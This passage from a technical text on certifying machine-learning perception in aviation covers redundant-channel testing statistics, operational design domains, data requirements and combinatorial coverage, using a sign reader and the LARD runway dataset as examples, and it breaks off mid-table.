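All the savings from testing channels separately require the tester to know ρ. Gottschalk and colleagues therefore ask how many tests it would take to show that ρ is small enough. They assume the most favourable outcome, in which the channels are independent and the measured correlation is exactly zero. By a standard approximation due to Fisher, the uncertainty in that measurement is about *z*/√*N*, where *z* comes from the normal distribution and depends on the confidence required. For the saving to be close to that of independent channels, ρ must be no larger than about *p*_sub, which is √*p* for a system target of *p*. This gives

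*z*/√*N* ≤ √*p*, and therefore *N* ≥ *z*²/*p*

For 95% confidence they use *z*² = 2.706, so the running example needs about 270,000 tests, nearly as many as the direct test that redundancy was supposed to replace. (They describe the interval as two-sided, but 2.706 is the one-sided value. The two-sided value, 3.84, would require 384,000 tests. A one-sided bound is reasonable here because only positive correlation is dangerous, and the conclusion is the same either way.)

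Fisher's approximation is unreliable when coincident failures are very rare, so a developer can't use it to support the weaker claim that ρ is below 0.01. By the same formula, 27,000 images would be enough for that claim, and the table requires only 4,000 tests per channel at that correlation. But suppose each channel is wrong on 0.092% of images and ρ is actually 0.05. The joint failure rate is then almost five times the target, yet a test of 27,000 images would have a 28% chance of containing no coincident failure. In that case, the developer would measure a correlation of about zero and approve the system.

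Butler and Finelli explain why such shortcuts fail in general. In the formula for system failure, the probability that both channels fail is not multiplied by another small number. Unless testers can assume independence, they have to show that this probability is as small as the target, which requires the direct testing that the shortcut was meant to avoid. Butler and Finelli illustrate this with software versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing will most likely show no coincident failure. A tester who concluded that they were independent would put their joint failure rate at about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, 1,000 times too low.

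Redundancy can still help a system pass the direct test. In the earlier example of two networks, one weak in low sun and the other in fog, each network is wrong on 0.25% of images. Either network alone would make about 750 errors in 300,000 independent tests. Both are wrong together on about 2.2 images in a million, so the pair would have a roughly even chance of completing those tests without both networks being wrong on the same image.

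### One withheld test set for both networks

Testing two networks on separate test sets, as the sign reader's requirement RSC-A4 requires, can't reveal how often both fail on the same image. If each network is wrong on 0.25% of its test images, the rate at which both are wrong together could be anything from zero to 0.25%.

A better arrangement is to develop the networks on separate data and use a common data set for the final test. Each team would collect its own training and validation images, along with a test set for tracking its progress. A third group would collect and label the common test set and withhold it from both teams. Once the teams had frozen their networks and the monitor's threshold, the third group would run the complete system on every case. It would measure safety by counting wrong outputs that passed the monitor and signs that both networks missed, and availability by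 counting outputs that the monitor blocked.

The group should record which kind of error each network made, not just that it failed. Salako and Muhammad found that an assessor who lacks this detail can be far too optimistic after a failure. In one of their examples, accounting for the type of failure increased the further failure-free operation needed about 1,000-fold.

The common set will be expensive to label because the group has to check the images on which the networks agree, which are nearly all of them. Software can find every disagreement between the networks without labels, but the dangerous cases are those in which they agree and are wrong.

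Wrong labels in the common set can also distort the count in either direction. If both networks find a sign correctly but the label is wrong, the test records a coincident failure that didn't happen. Reviewing every recorded coincidence by hand would correct this, and there should be few to review. The opposite error is harder to find, because if the common labels contain the displaced-threshold mistake described earlier and both networks have learned it, the test records a success. The third group should therefore write its own labelling instructions from the system requirements instead of borrowing them from either team.

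If the system fails the test and the teams retrain the networks on the failures, the next attempt needs new cases. Each attempt also gives a bad system another chance to pass by luck. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 uses has a 14% chance of passing at least one of three tests, so the permitted 5% risk of passing such a system has to cover all the attempts together.

This test is much smaller for less demanding targets. The runway detector's limit of 10⁻⁴ per approach would require about 30,000 approaches without a failure. Its certification set has only nine flights, but a simulator could produce the approaches if the certifier accepted simulated ones as evidence.

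### A second channel that might be perfect

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) avoids the problem of correlation by making the channels unequal. The approach grew out of the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Its main channel had about 100,000 lines of code and was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. A much simpler hard-wired channel could also shut down the reactor. An assessor might believe that the simple channel had no faults, which nobody could plausibly claim of the main channel's software.

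Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. A has a probability *p*_A of failing on a given demand. B is perfect if it will never fail in a way that matters, however long it operates, and *p*_B is the probability that it isn't perfect. If either channel can make the system safe, the system fails only when A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby pessimistically assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Then

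P(system fails) ≤ *p*_A × *p*_B

They can multiply these two numbers because imperfection is a property of B that doesn't vary with the demand. For a given *p*_A, learning that B contains a fault somewhere doesn't change the probability that A will fail on the next demand. Multiplying two ordinary failure rates isn't valid, because some demands are hard for both channels.

An assessor doesn't know *p*_A and *p*_B exactly, and one misunderstood requirement could affect both channels. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability *C* for such common faults:

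P(system fails) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*_A × *p*_B

*p*_A and *p*_B are the assessor's estimates, assuming no common fault. The suggested values are 10⁻⁵ for *C*, 10⁻³ for *p*_A and 10⁻² for *p*_B, which give about 2 × 10⁻⁵. That would not meet the requirement in the running example, where common faults alone use up the whole allowance.

*Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) offers a different treatment that doesn't require the assessor's beliefs about the two channels to be independent. The assessor multiplies the claimed failure probabilities and adds the doubts about them. If the assessor is 97.5% confident that *p*_A is below 10⁻³, and equally confident that *p*_B is below 10⁻², the system meets the target of 10⁻⁵ with 95% confidence. About 3,700 failure-free tests would support the claim for A, compared with 300,000 to test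 the whole system directly against the target. The claim for B depends on analysis, and the doubts have to include any doubt about common faults.

A DNN could serve as channel A, which needs only a measured failure rate. Littlewood and Rushby consider random testing practical for failure rates down to about 10⁻⁴. They require test cases that occur with the same probabilities as in operation and a sound way to tell right answers from wrong ones. For a perception network, this means representative images with correct labels.

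A perception network could not serve as channel B. One genuine error on a test image proves that it is imperfect, so *p*_B becomes 1 and the bound is no better than A's failure rate. Retraining doesn't restore the claim, because the retrained network is a new channel that needs its own evidence. Even if a network had no known errors, nobody could prove it perfect, because there is no written specification of a runway or a sign to check it against. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) say in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that engineers need a nearly complete understanding of a critical component's behaviour, and they consider this infeasible for machine learning. A small network with a precise specification, such as one for collision avoidance, might be an exception if engineers could verify it fully.

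In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues relax perfection to "quasi-perfection", a failure probability so small that it is practically zero. This doesn't help a perception network either, since tests would have to show an even lower failure rate than the system needs.

The sign reader's monitor looks like a better candidate because its comparison of two boxes is simple enough to verify. But verification would show only that the monitor compares the boxes correctly, and two networks can produce matching boxes that are both wrong. Littlewood and Rushby describe a similar problem on American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997. A monitor on the Airbus A300 treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. When the aircraft stalled and actually rolled that fast, the monitor worked as specified and triggered a reset that blanked the pilots'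 displays while they were trying to recover. How well a monitored property matches the real event varies from case to case, so Littlewood and Rushby treat it as a matter of reliability, not perfection.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends keeping machine learning out of the guards, the components that detect when a vehicle is about to leave its safe limits. Bloomfield and Rushby also favour conventional guards, but note that many guards need machine learning to perceive their surroundings. For the sign reader, the map-based channel suggested earlier might avoid this need. Engineers might credibly claim that its program logic is perfect. They couldn't claim the same for the map or the position measurement, so they would still have to measure how often errors in those inputs coincide with signs the camera network misses.

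## Turning operating conditions into data requirements

A failure rate measured in tests applies only to the conditions that the tests covered. If the sign reader passed 300,000 tests by day, those results would not show how well it reads signs at night. Before developers collect images, they therefore have to write down where, when and in what weather the system will operate, and turn that description into requirements that a reviewer can check the images against.

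The table shows these steps for the sign reader. The sign reader's developers went straight from operating conditions to data requirements, so the division between OD and ODD is illustrative.

| Step | What it states | Sign reader |
|---|---|---|
| Concept of operations | Who uses the system, and for what | Warns a taxiing crew about to pass a "do not enter" sign |
| Operational domain (OD) | Conditions for the whole system | Three airports, by day, in fair weather, rain, snow or fog |
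| Operational design domain (ODD) | Parameters and ranges for the learned component | Camera 10 to 16 metres from the sign and 1.0 to 1.9 metres above the ground |
| Data requirement | What a dataset must contain | Images of signs in fog |
| Tag | What one image shows | FOG |

### From intended use to parameters and ranges

*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes how to derive an ODD from a concept of operations. Developers start with the users, their tasks and some operating scenarios, including ones in which the system is outside its limits. They then write the OD as a table in which each row names an attribute, such as altitude, and marks its values as included or excluded. Next, they break the system down into functions and decide which ones a network will perform. Finally, they select the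 OD attributes that matter to the network and convert them into quantities that the network receives.

The conversion can replace a parameter with a different one. The group's example is a collision-avoidance system whose OD covers altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet. The network that recommends climbing or descending needs only the difference in altitude between the two aircraft. The OD permits vertical speeds of up to 5,000 feet per minute, so two aircraft, one climbing and the other descending, can close a gap of 5,000 feet in 30 seconds. If the network's look-ahead time is 30 seconds, its ODD must include altitude differences of at least 5,000 feet.

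The ODD table has two more columns than the OD table, one for the expected distribution of each parameter and one for the sensor that measures it. Attributes in neither table are assumed to have no effect on the system, but the developers still have to validate that assumption.

Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper, which the proposed Issue 3 would extend, contains the objectives behind this sequence. Werner and colleagues quote the main ones:

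- CO-04: document the concept of operations, with a focus on the OD and on operational limitations and assumptions.
- CO-06: analyse the system's functions and allocate them down to the lowest level.
- DA-03: define the ODD's parameters "and trace them to the corresponding parameters pertaining to the OD", where there are any.
- DA-06: describe a preliminary architecture for the learned component.

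EASA also expects subject-matter experts to review the parameters for correctness and completeness (objective DA-07). Applicants then write quality requirements for the data and verify the data against them. EASA intends this data management to address the correctness, completeness and representativeness of both the training and verification datasets. EASA doesn't prescribe tools or methods, and Werner and colleagues want to fill that gap.

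Mistakes made early in the sequence undermine the later steps. In a 2026 paper for a meeting of the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA described AI assurance as evidence that a system performs safely within its "declared operational domain". If that domain is declared incorrectly, all the evidence collected for it will be about the wrong operating conditions.

### Sorting data by their place in the ODD

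*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) developed the vocabulary that the coming ED-324 standard is to use. EUROCAE lists Kaakai as one of the chairs of the group writing that standard.

Developers obtain an operational design domain (ODD) by allocating the operational domain (OD) to one layer of the system, as they would allocate requirements. The learned constituent, which is the network together with its conventional pre- and post-processing, has a separate ODD from the network itself. The network's ODD may be smaller than the constituent's if data are scarce, or larger if the developers want a margin of robustness.

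Kaakai and colleagues group the parameters as environmental, operational or system health. Environmental parameters include weather and, for a camera, brightness, contrast and blur. Operational parameters include speed, altitude and pitch. System health parameters cover whether the system has to keep working with a failed sensor or a worn part. The sign reader's data requirements contain no system health parameters.

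Their example is a network used during take-off. The constituent's ODD runs from Mach 0 to 0.4, and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. In the example there are too few data from take-offs below sea level to train a network, so the network's own ODD starts at sea level. The same data point can therefore belong to different categories:

| Mach number and altitude | For the network | For the constituent |
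|---|---|---|
| 0.1 at 0 ft | Edge case | Nominal |
| 0.4 at 0 ft | Corner case | Edge case |
| 0.4 at −1,300 ft | Outlier | Corner case |
| 0 at 15,000 ft | Infeasible corner case | Infeasible corner case |

Nominal data lie in the interior of the ODD. An edge case has one parameter at the limit of its range, a corner case has two or more, and an outlier lies outside the ODD. The paper's formal definition of a corner case requires only one extreme value, which would make every edge case a corner case too, but its examples all have two. A corner is infeasible if its combination of extreme values can't occur. For example, no aircraft stands still at 15,000 feet before take-off, because no airport has a runway that high.

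Some bad data fall within every range listed for the ODD. For example, a scaling error can record a reading taken at 20,000 feet as 2,000 feet, which puts it inside the ODD. Kaakai and colleagues call such a reading an inlier. A novelty also falls within every listed range, but it belongs outside the ODD because the list lacks a parameter, such as air temperature.

Each category leads to different requirements. The network must behave correctly on edge cases and feasible corner cases, so the developers need examples of both. It must never receive data that are inside the constituent's ODD but outside the network's, so conventional software has to recognise a take-off below sea level and handle it another way. For inliers, Kaakai and colleagues suggest cross-checking against dissimilar or independent inputs, because the error cannot be detected from the faulty value alone.

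The scheme works better for conditions with numerical limits than for those that are only named. If an ODD permits visibility down to 800 metres, developers can collect images close to that limit. The sign reader's requirements include fog but no visibility value, so nobody can tell which of its images are edge cases of fog.

Car makers usually start from scenarios instead. A scenario describes a situation that develops over time, such as a car approaching a crossing at night in the rain while a pedestrian steps out. Developers vary the speeds, distances and weather, and test the whole vehicle. Kaakai and colleagues divide up the individual inputs that a network may receive, regardless of scenario. They consider automotive guidance hard to apply directly to aviation, which has different regulations, stricter assurance and established practices that a new standard has to fit. The terms also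 differ, since "ODD" in the automotive standard SAE J3016 refers to the whole driving system and is closer to what EASA calls the OD.

A list of inputs is enough for a network that processes one image at a time. It is less suited to Pai's version of the sign warning, which confirms a sign only after six detections in 12 successive images. Developers of such a system also need image sequences, and so something like scenarios.

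### How limits on a landing become limits on an image

*How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen et al., 2024) describes how to translate the limits of a safe approach, expressed in degrees and nautical miles, into requirements for the images a network receives. The system estimates an aircraft's position from a camera image of the runway. A network first draws a box around the runway, a second stage finds the runway's corners, and conventional software calculates the position. The dataset, LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), is for the network that draws the box.

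The starting point is a "generic landing approach cone", defined by six ranges:

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the track to the aiming point | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | −2.2° to −3.8° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Yaw, relative to the runway | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |

Cappi and colleagues then narrowed the ODD as they learned the limits of the network and the dataset. A detector can't tell which of two parallel runways the crew has been cleared to use, so they required that the aircraft be in the approach cone of only one runway. That runway had to have the usual stripes at its threshold and be fully visible. They later limited the ODD to clear daylight, because their image source, Google Earth Studio, could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes. The group has since added Microsoft Flight Simulator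 as a source, which removes the need for the limit to clear daylight.

Such restrictions are legitimate only if the people who design the rest of the aircraft also know about them. Cappi and colleagues say the restrictions must be taken back to the system level and negotiated there. Otherwise, a network whose ODD covers only clear weather could be installed in an aircraft that lands in rain.

The conditions also affect one another. The aiming point is 300 metres beyond the runway threshold, so an aircraft less than 300 metres (0.16 nautical miles) from the aiming point has already crossed the threshold, and the start of the runway is no longer in its forward-facing camera's view. The requirement for a fully visible runway therefore rules out the shortest distances in the published range.

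At the level of images, the ODD is at first just the infinite set of all images that a camera might take during such landings. Nobody can check a dataset against that. Geometry supplies the first usable limits. If a point on the runway is a distance *X* to the side of the camera, *Y* below it and *Z* ahead of it, it appears in the image at

*u* = *f X*/*Z* and *v* = *f Y*/*Z*,

measured in pixels from the centre, where *f* is the focal length in pixels. (In practice one matrix first converts the runway's position into the camera's coordinates, taking account of yaw, pitch and roll, and a second matrix does this projection.)

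Take a runway 45 metres wide and 3,000 metres long, seen from 3 nautical miles on a 3° path. The camera is level, points parallel to the runway and has a focal length of 2,000 pixels. The box around the runway then has these properties:

| Property of the box | Aircraft on the centreline | Aircraft at a lateral angle of 4° |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 17 pixels | 68 pixels |
| Height | 40 pixels | 40 pixels |
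| Height divided by width | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Share of the box that is runway | 82% | 21% |

Seen from the centreline, the distant runway is a narrow upright shape that nearly fills its bounding box, while from the side it slants across a wide box that is mostly grass. The 4° limit therefore corresponds to a range of shapes that a program can measure in any labelled image. In LARD, most runways fill between 20% and 80% of their boxes, close to the two values calculated here.

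The camera has to be part of the ODD too. With half the focal length, the box seen from the centreline would shrink from about 690 square pixels to about 170, and a network trained on the larger boxes might not find the runway.

Geometry doesn't capture what makes a runway recognisable, so Cappi and colleagues also asked domain experts to sort the contents of a scene:

- Primary concepts are essential, such as the four-sided shape, the clear border and the main markings.
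- Secondary concepts help but may be absent, such as the control tower, parallel taxiways or tyre marks.
- Tertiary concepts should make no difference, such as the colour of the vegetation or nearby mountains.
- Quaternary concepts count against a runway. Cars and a central divider, for instance, suggest a motorway.

The sorting depends on distance, because the threshold stripes and runway number are invisible from a few kilometres away. The sorting also suggests what data to collect. For example, if the network must work without tyre marks, the dataset needs images of runways without them. Developers can later use explainability methods, which estimate which parts of an image a network relied on, to check whether it is detecting runways by nearby mountains.

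### Checking LARD against four requirements

Cappi and colleagues wrote four data quality requirements and examined LARD against each.

| Requirement | How they checked it | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Source suitability: the images come from an appropriate source | Chose a generator with high-quality images and control over the camera's position | Comparison with real camera images, which they left to future work |
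| Completeness: the data cover the operating conditions and scenarios | Plotted the aircraft positions within the cone and the airports on a world map | How much coverage would be enough |
| Representativeness: each parameter covers its range and has the specified distribution | Compared the training and test images by runway position, box shape and box size | Whether the test images have the right distribution |
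| Accuracy: the labels are correct and unambiguous | Calculated the runway's corners from its known position | Errors in the calculation, and hidden corners in real images |

The comparison for representativeness found the training and test sets broadly similar. Runways in the real images tend to sit slightly to the lower right, probably because of the cameras' position in the cockpit. Few images have large boxes, which could make the network perform worse close to the runway. But the landing cone specifies ranges without distributions, so Cappi and colleagues had no reference distributions for the ODD. They assumed that the test set represented the ODD faithfully and compared the training set with it, which would not reveal a bias shared by both sets.

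They consider the accuracy requirement directly satisfied by the automatic projection of the corners. There is reason for caution, because a program also calculated the sign reader's misplaced label boxes automatically.

Two years later, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) checked each of LARD's 12,212 training images against the same ODD. Only 7,868 of them, or 64%, were inside it.

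This is consistent with the earlier plot, in which the training positions span the whole cone. Completeness concerns whether the images cover every part of the ODD, and a dataset can fill the cone even if thousands of its other images lie outside it. The plot also showed only the aircraft's position, so an image taken from a permitted position at 15° of roll would still have appeared inside the cone.

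The count covers only the landing cone. LARD's metadata include the airport, runway, position, attitude and estimated time of day, but not the weather or lighting, so Dario and colleagues could not check those conditions for each image. The share of images that meet the whole ODD could be lower than 64%, though weather is unlikely to reduce it much because the generator cannot produce bad weather.

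Images from outside the ODD may still be useful for training. A network that has seen slightly steeper approaches may do better at the limit of the permitted range, which is why Kaakai and colleagues allow a network's ODD to be larger than the OD. The developers then have to declare the larger ODD and meet its data requirements. Dario and colleagues discarded the 4,344 outside images and split the remaining 27 runways into 22 for training and five for validation. Images from outside the ODD do more harm in a test set, because they change the score without measuring performance within the ODD. A developer who cited all 12,212 images as evidence for this ODD would overstate the amount of relevant data by more than half.

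### The sign reader's twenty values

Dmitriev and colleagues wrote much simpler requirements for the sign reader. Its datasets must contain images with each of 20 values, which belong to six conditions:

| Condition | Required values |
|---|---|
| Airport | San Francisco, Boston Logan, San Diego |
| Weather | Fair, rain, snow, fog |
| Time of day | Dawn, morning, afternoon, dusk |
| Distance to the sign | 10–12 m, 12–14 m, 14–16 m |
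| Camera height above the ground | 1.0–1.3 m, 1.3–1.6 m, 1.6–1.9 m |
| Sideways offset from the sign's centre line | 0–0.7 m, 0.7–1.4 m, 1.4–2 m |

A reviewer can check every one of these requirements, which is an improvement on asking for "varied" images. But if the table is read literally, four well-chosen images would satisfy all 20, because each image has one value for each of the six conditions and no condition has more than four values. The table sets no minimum number of images and no proportions. It also doesn't specify which values must occur together, so a dataset could satisfy it even if fog appeared only at Boston in the morning.

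The group derived the distances from the operating conditions of the level D version, which only reads signs aloud, but the level C version has to warn the crew or brake in time. By Pai's figures, an aircraft taxiing at 30 knots needs about 20 metres to brake, so a system that first recognises a sign at 16 metres would be too late even if it braked at once.

Adding images from 85 metres, the distance in Pai's calculation, wouldn't be enough to fix this. The developers chose standard box shapes 15 pixels high for the first network. A sign that is 15 pixels high in an image taken from 13 metres would be only about 2 pixels high from 85 metres. The system would need higher-resolution images, which would mean changing the camera or the network as well as the dataset. A reviewer who checked only that the images matched the table would miss these problems, because the mismatch is between the table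 and the intended use.

### Links between requirements and images

Dmitriev and colleagues connected the table with the images by tagging the image files while preparing the data. They developed a tool, DataTrace, that fetches the requirements from a database and links each one to the images that carry its tag. It produces a matrix of requirements against images and a histogram of the number of images per requirement.

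Developers can follow the links from requirements to images to find missing data. If no image is tagged for snow, for instance, a requirement is unmet. They can also follow the links from images back to requirements to find data that no requirement calls for, much as conventional tracing finds lines of code without a purpose. For example, the images for the sign reader's first network came from four airports, but the table lists only three. Any image from the fourth airport still in the dataset would match no airport requirement, so the developers would have to remove it or add the airport to the list.

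A link shows only that an image has a tag. The tag itself can be wrong in several ways:

- A simulator's setting may not be visible in the result. With fog switched on, a sign 10 metres away can still look perfectly clear.
- Some values look alike. A person who sees a single image of a low sun can't easily tell dawn from dusk.
- Ranges can overlap at their ends. A sign at exactly 12 metres fits two of the distance requirements.
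- A tag can be too coarse. "Rain" covers drizzle, a downpour and drops on the lens.

An image can also show a condition that is missing from its records. For one of their tests, Dario and colleagues added artificial fog, blur and noise to LARD's test images but left the recorded position and attitude unchanged. A check based on those records would still count the foggy images as inside an ODD that excludes fog.

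Tagging errors matter most for conditions that appear in few images. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 images show fog, and the tagging process marks all of them correctly but also marks 1% of the others. The 99 false tags mean that about half of the images tagged as fog show none, even though the process tagged 99% of all images correctly. Dmitriev and colleagues reviewed a sample of the images against their requirements. In this example, a random sample of 200 images would contain only about four tagged as fog, too few to reveal the problem reliably. Reviewers should draw a separate sample for each tag value, or check every image if a value has only a few.

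Tagging large collections by hand is slow. *Specifying Operational Design Domain in Autonomous Driving for Comprehensive Data Evaluation* (2025) describes a partly automatic method in which AI models that handle both text and images refine the attributes of an ODD and look for them in a dataset. Its developers tested it on two common driving datasets. The method makes it practical to check old, untagged datasets, but the tagging model may miss a sign or pedestrian in the same conditions that are hard for the network under test, so people would still have to check its results for those conditions.

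Rabe, in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* (2026), proposes a more formal kind of tracing that uses scenarios. A scenario consists of the vehicle, any other moving objects and the environment. Each moving object has a region it may occupy, a range of speeds and a set of possible paths. Logical rules remove combinations that make no sense, such as a car crossing a motorway. A support function then maps each scenario *s* to the set *S*(*s*) of data points that show it. Dataset properties become conditions on these sets:

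- completeness: *S*(*s*) is not empty for any scenario *s* in the ODD;
- sufficient support: *S*(*s*) contains at least a stated number of data points;
- support distribution: the sizes of the sets reflect the ODD without bias.

The sufficiency condition would close the four-image loophole in the sign reader's table. Rabe would also use the mapping to remove data that the ODD doesn't need from existing datasets and to identify scenarios that need new data. He plans to test this on three well-known driving datasets and measure whether networks perform as well after the reduction. Until then, the proposal is a way to state data requirements precisely. It still depends on a person or program correctly identifying the scenario in each image.

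### Experts or recordings as the source of the ODD

So far, experts have supplied the parameters and ranges. They know the rules, the aircraft and the conditions in which crews get into trouble, but they find it hard to describe how parameters depend on each other. A table of ranges allows every combination of values, including ones that never occur.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the ODD from recordings instead. Every recorded state *x*ᵢ, for instance a combination of speeds and relative altitude, gets a score αᵢ that is 1 at that state and falls towards 0 with distance. The method combines the scores of all *N* recorded states:

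α(*x*) = 1 − (1 − α₁(*x*)) × … × (1 − α*ₙ*(*x*)), with *n* = *N*

A new state *x* counts as inside the ODD if α(*x*) reaches a threshold. The developers use held-out recordings to set that threshold so that only a chosen share of similar new recordings, such as 10%, falls outside. If they also have examples of forbidden states, the method narrows the influence of nearby recordings until those examples are excluded.

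The result follows irregular shapes much better than simple boundaries do. In one test, the group removed a region from the data of a collision-avoidance system. The smallest convex shape around the remaining data wrongly accepted 55% of test points from that region. The new method wrongly accepted 4.2%, or 0.55% when given examples of what to exclude.

Another test compared the inferred ODD with a known one, using 622,110 recorded states for the vertical part of the collision-avoidance system and 385,925 for the horizontal part. More than 99% of the points that the method accepted belonged to the known ODD. But at the threshold meant to exclude 10% of new recordings, it accepted only 59% of the test points that belonged to the vertical ODD and 46% of those that belonged to the horizontal one. The recordings did not cover large parts of the permitted domain.

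Christensen and colleagues rightly conclude from this that the method finds where data are dense, not where operation is safe. The inferred ODD includes any unsafe conditions in the recordings and omits valid conditions missing from them. Using it to check the same data for completeness is therefore circular. If an airline recorded a year of landings without snow, the inferred ODD would contain no snow, and the dataset would appear complete. Holding back some of the recordings for the check wouldn't help, because they would contain no snow either.

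Werner and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, sensibly say that developers may search existing recorded datasets for attributes the experts forgot, but should not generate the ODD from a dataset alone. Christensen and colleagues also intend their method to support experts, mainly where expert knowledge is limited.

Kaakai and colleagues' take-off example shows how expert specifications and recorded data can correct each other. The specified ODD stops at Mach 0.4, but heavy cargo aircraft can exceed that speed during take-off. Recordings from cargo flights would reveal the mistake, and the experts would then have to decide whether to extend the range or exclude those aircraft. For airports below sea level, recordings would be misleading because they include too few take-offs. The system-level ODD should keep the experts' range in this case, and developers should either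 collect more data or have the network hand over to conventional software below sea level.

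## Whether the data cover every combination of conditions

The sign reader's 20 data requirements specify single values, not combinations such as fog at dusk. A network might work in afternoon fog and on a clear evening at dusk, yet fail in fog at dusk. To get evidence about such cases, developers have to decide which values must appear together, then count how many of those combinations the data contain.

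### Coverage depends on a list

A dataset is complete if it has examples from every relevant part of the ODD, and coverage measures how close it comes to that. *SCOUT* (2025), a framework for assessing driving data, defines coverage as the degree to which a dataset includes "all of the possible" conditions, behaviours and hazards in the ODD. Nobody can calculate coverage under this definition, because there is no list of everything possible.

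Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, offer a definition that works in practice. Developers choose the parameters, divide each into a finite number of values, and choose *t*, the number of parameters to consider together. If *U*ᵗ is the set of valid combinations of *t* values, and *D*ᵗ is the set of those that occur in dataset *D*, then

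coverage = |*D*ᵗ| / |*U*ᵗ|

When the ratio is 1, the dataset is complete for that list and that *t*. A claim of "95% coverage" cannot be interpreted unless the developers state which parameters they used, how they divided them, how many they combined and which combinations they excluded as invalid.

The sign reader's six parameters are airport (3 values), weather (4), time of day (4), distance (3), camera height (3) and sideways offset (3). Weather and time of day form 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values. Eight other pairs of parameters form 12 pairs of values each, and the remaining six form 9 each, for a total of 166 pairs of values. Choosing one value for every parameter gives 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 full combinations, or cells.

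| What must appear in the data | Number | Fewest images needed | Most that four images can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value | 20 | 4 | 100% |
| Every pair of values | 166 | 16 | 36% |
| Every triple of values | 732 | At least 48 | 11% |
| Every cell | 1,296 | 1,296 | 0.3% |

The same four images therefore meet the first standard but fall far short of the last. Covering every pair of values takes at least 16 images, because each image can show only one of the 16 combinations of weather and time of day. Sixteen images are enough if the developers choose the values of the other four parameters carefully.

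EASA's guidance doesn't make clear which coverage standard applies, and it sets no numerical threshold. According to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), objective DM-08 calls for test data that cover the whole ODD with the "necessary level" of completeness, while objective LM-16 anticipates coverage of pairs of conditions.

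The traceability matrix that Dmitriev and colleagues published for the sign reader lists 552 images. Even if no two images shared a cell, they would fill only 43% of the 1,296 cells. The matrix doesn't show how many cells they do fill, because it gives totals only for single tags. For example, 48 images are tagged as San Diego and 48 as snow, and these totals would be the same whether none of the San Diego images showed snow or all of them did. Distance and height each have one tag that applies to all 552 images, so the matrix doesn't show how many images fall in each range. The four weather tags add up to 480, which suggests that 72 images have no weather tag.

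### How the count grows and shrinks

The main attraction of pairwise testing is that it still needs few images when developers add parameters. Suppose they add four with three values each: dirt on the lens, lighting of the sign, wear of the paint and wetness of the pavement. Each one triples the number of cells, so the total rises from 1,296 to 104,976, while the number of pairs rises only from 166 to 460. Each image now shows 45 pairs, so fewer than 30 well-chosen images could still cover them all.

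Developers can also exclude combinations. Excluding snow at San Francisco and San Diego removes 2 × 4 × 27 = 216 cells and leaves 1,080. The 552 images could then cover up to 51% of the remaining cells, although the dataset hasn't changed. The exclusion is sensible, but snow can still occur at those airports, though very rarely, so the system must also not be used there in snow.

### What a range hides

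Airports are discrete values, but distance is continuous, so the developers had to divide it into ranges. A single image taken at 11.9 metres counts as covering the range from 10 to 12 metres, and so would a hundred images taken at 11.9 metres, even with none from any closer. If a network starts to miss signs beyond 15.5 metres, images taken at 14.5 metres count as covering the last range without revealing the fault.

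Narrower ranges expose such gaps but also change the score. If the developers halved every range for distance, height and offset, there would be 10,368 cells, and the 552 images could fill at most about 5% of them.

*Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024) describes the assumption behind such ranges, which testers call the uniformity hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a test gives the same result whichever value in the range the tester picks. In the paper's example of a car's brakes, one range runs from 30 to 80 km/h, so a test at 35 km/h stands in for one at 72 km/h. This is a strong assumption, because the braking distance from 72 km/h is about four times that from 35 km/h.

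In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) adapts the rule to learned systems, saying that developers should keep dividing the operating conditions until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each cell. He concedes that hardly anyone could do this systematically with realistic resources, and recommends dividing as finely as possible. The rule is also circular, because developers can find out whether the failure rate varies within a cell only by testing several points inside it. A partial remedy that takes little effort is to require images close to both ends of every range.

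### Shrinking the space for a collision-avoidance system

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, set the strictest standard, which is that the data must reach every remaining cell. To make that feasible, the group, from the German Aerospace Center, first removes as many cells as it can justify. The method has five steps:

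1. Group parameters that describe similar conditions, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, and check that the grouping hides no safety-relevant difference.
2. Work out how the remaining parameters depend on each other, separating relationships that follow from physics from those that developers can only estimate from data.
3. Turn these relationships into constraints that remove impossible or non-critical combinations.
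4. Divide each parameter into bins, with narrower bins where a small change matters more for safety.
5. Check which combinations of bins contain at least one data point, list the empty ones, and create new scenarios to fill them.

The group tried the method on VerticalCAS, an experimental system that tells a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft (the intruder). It has five inputs:

| Input | Range | Bins at first | Bins kept |
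|---|---|---|---|
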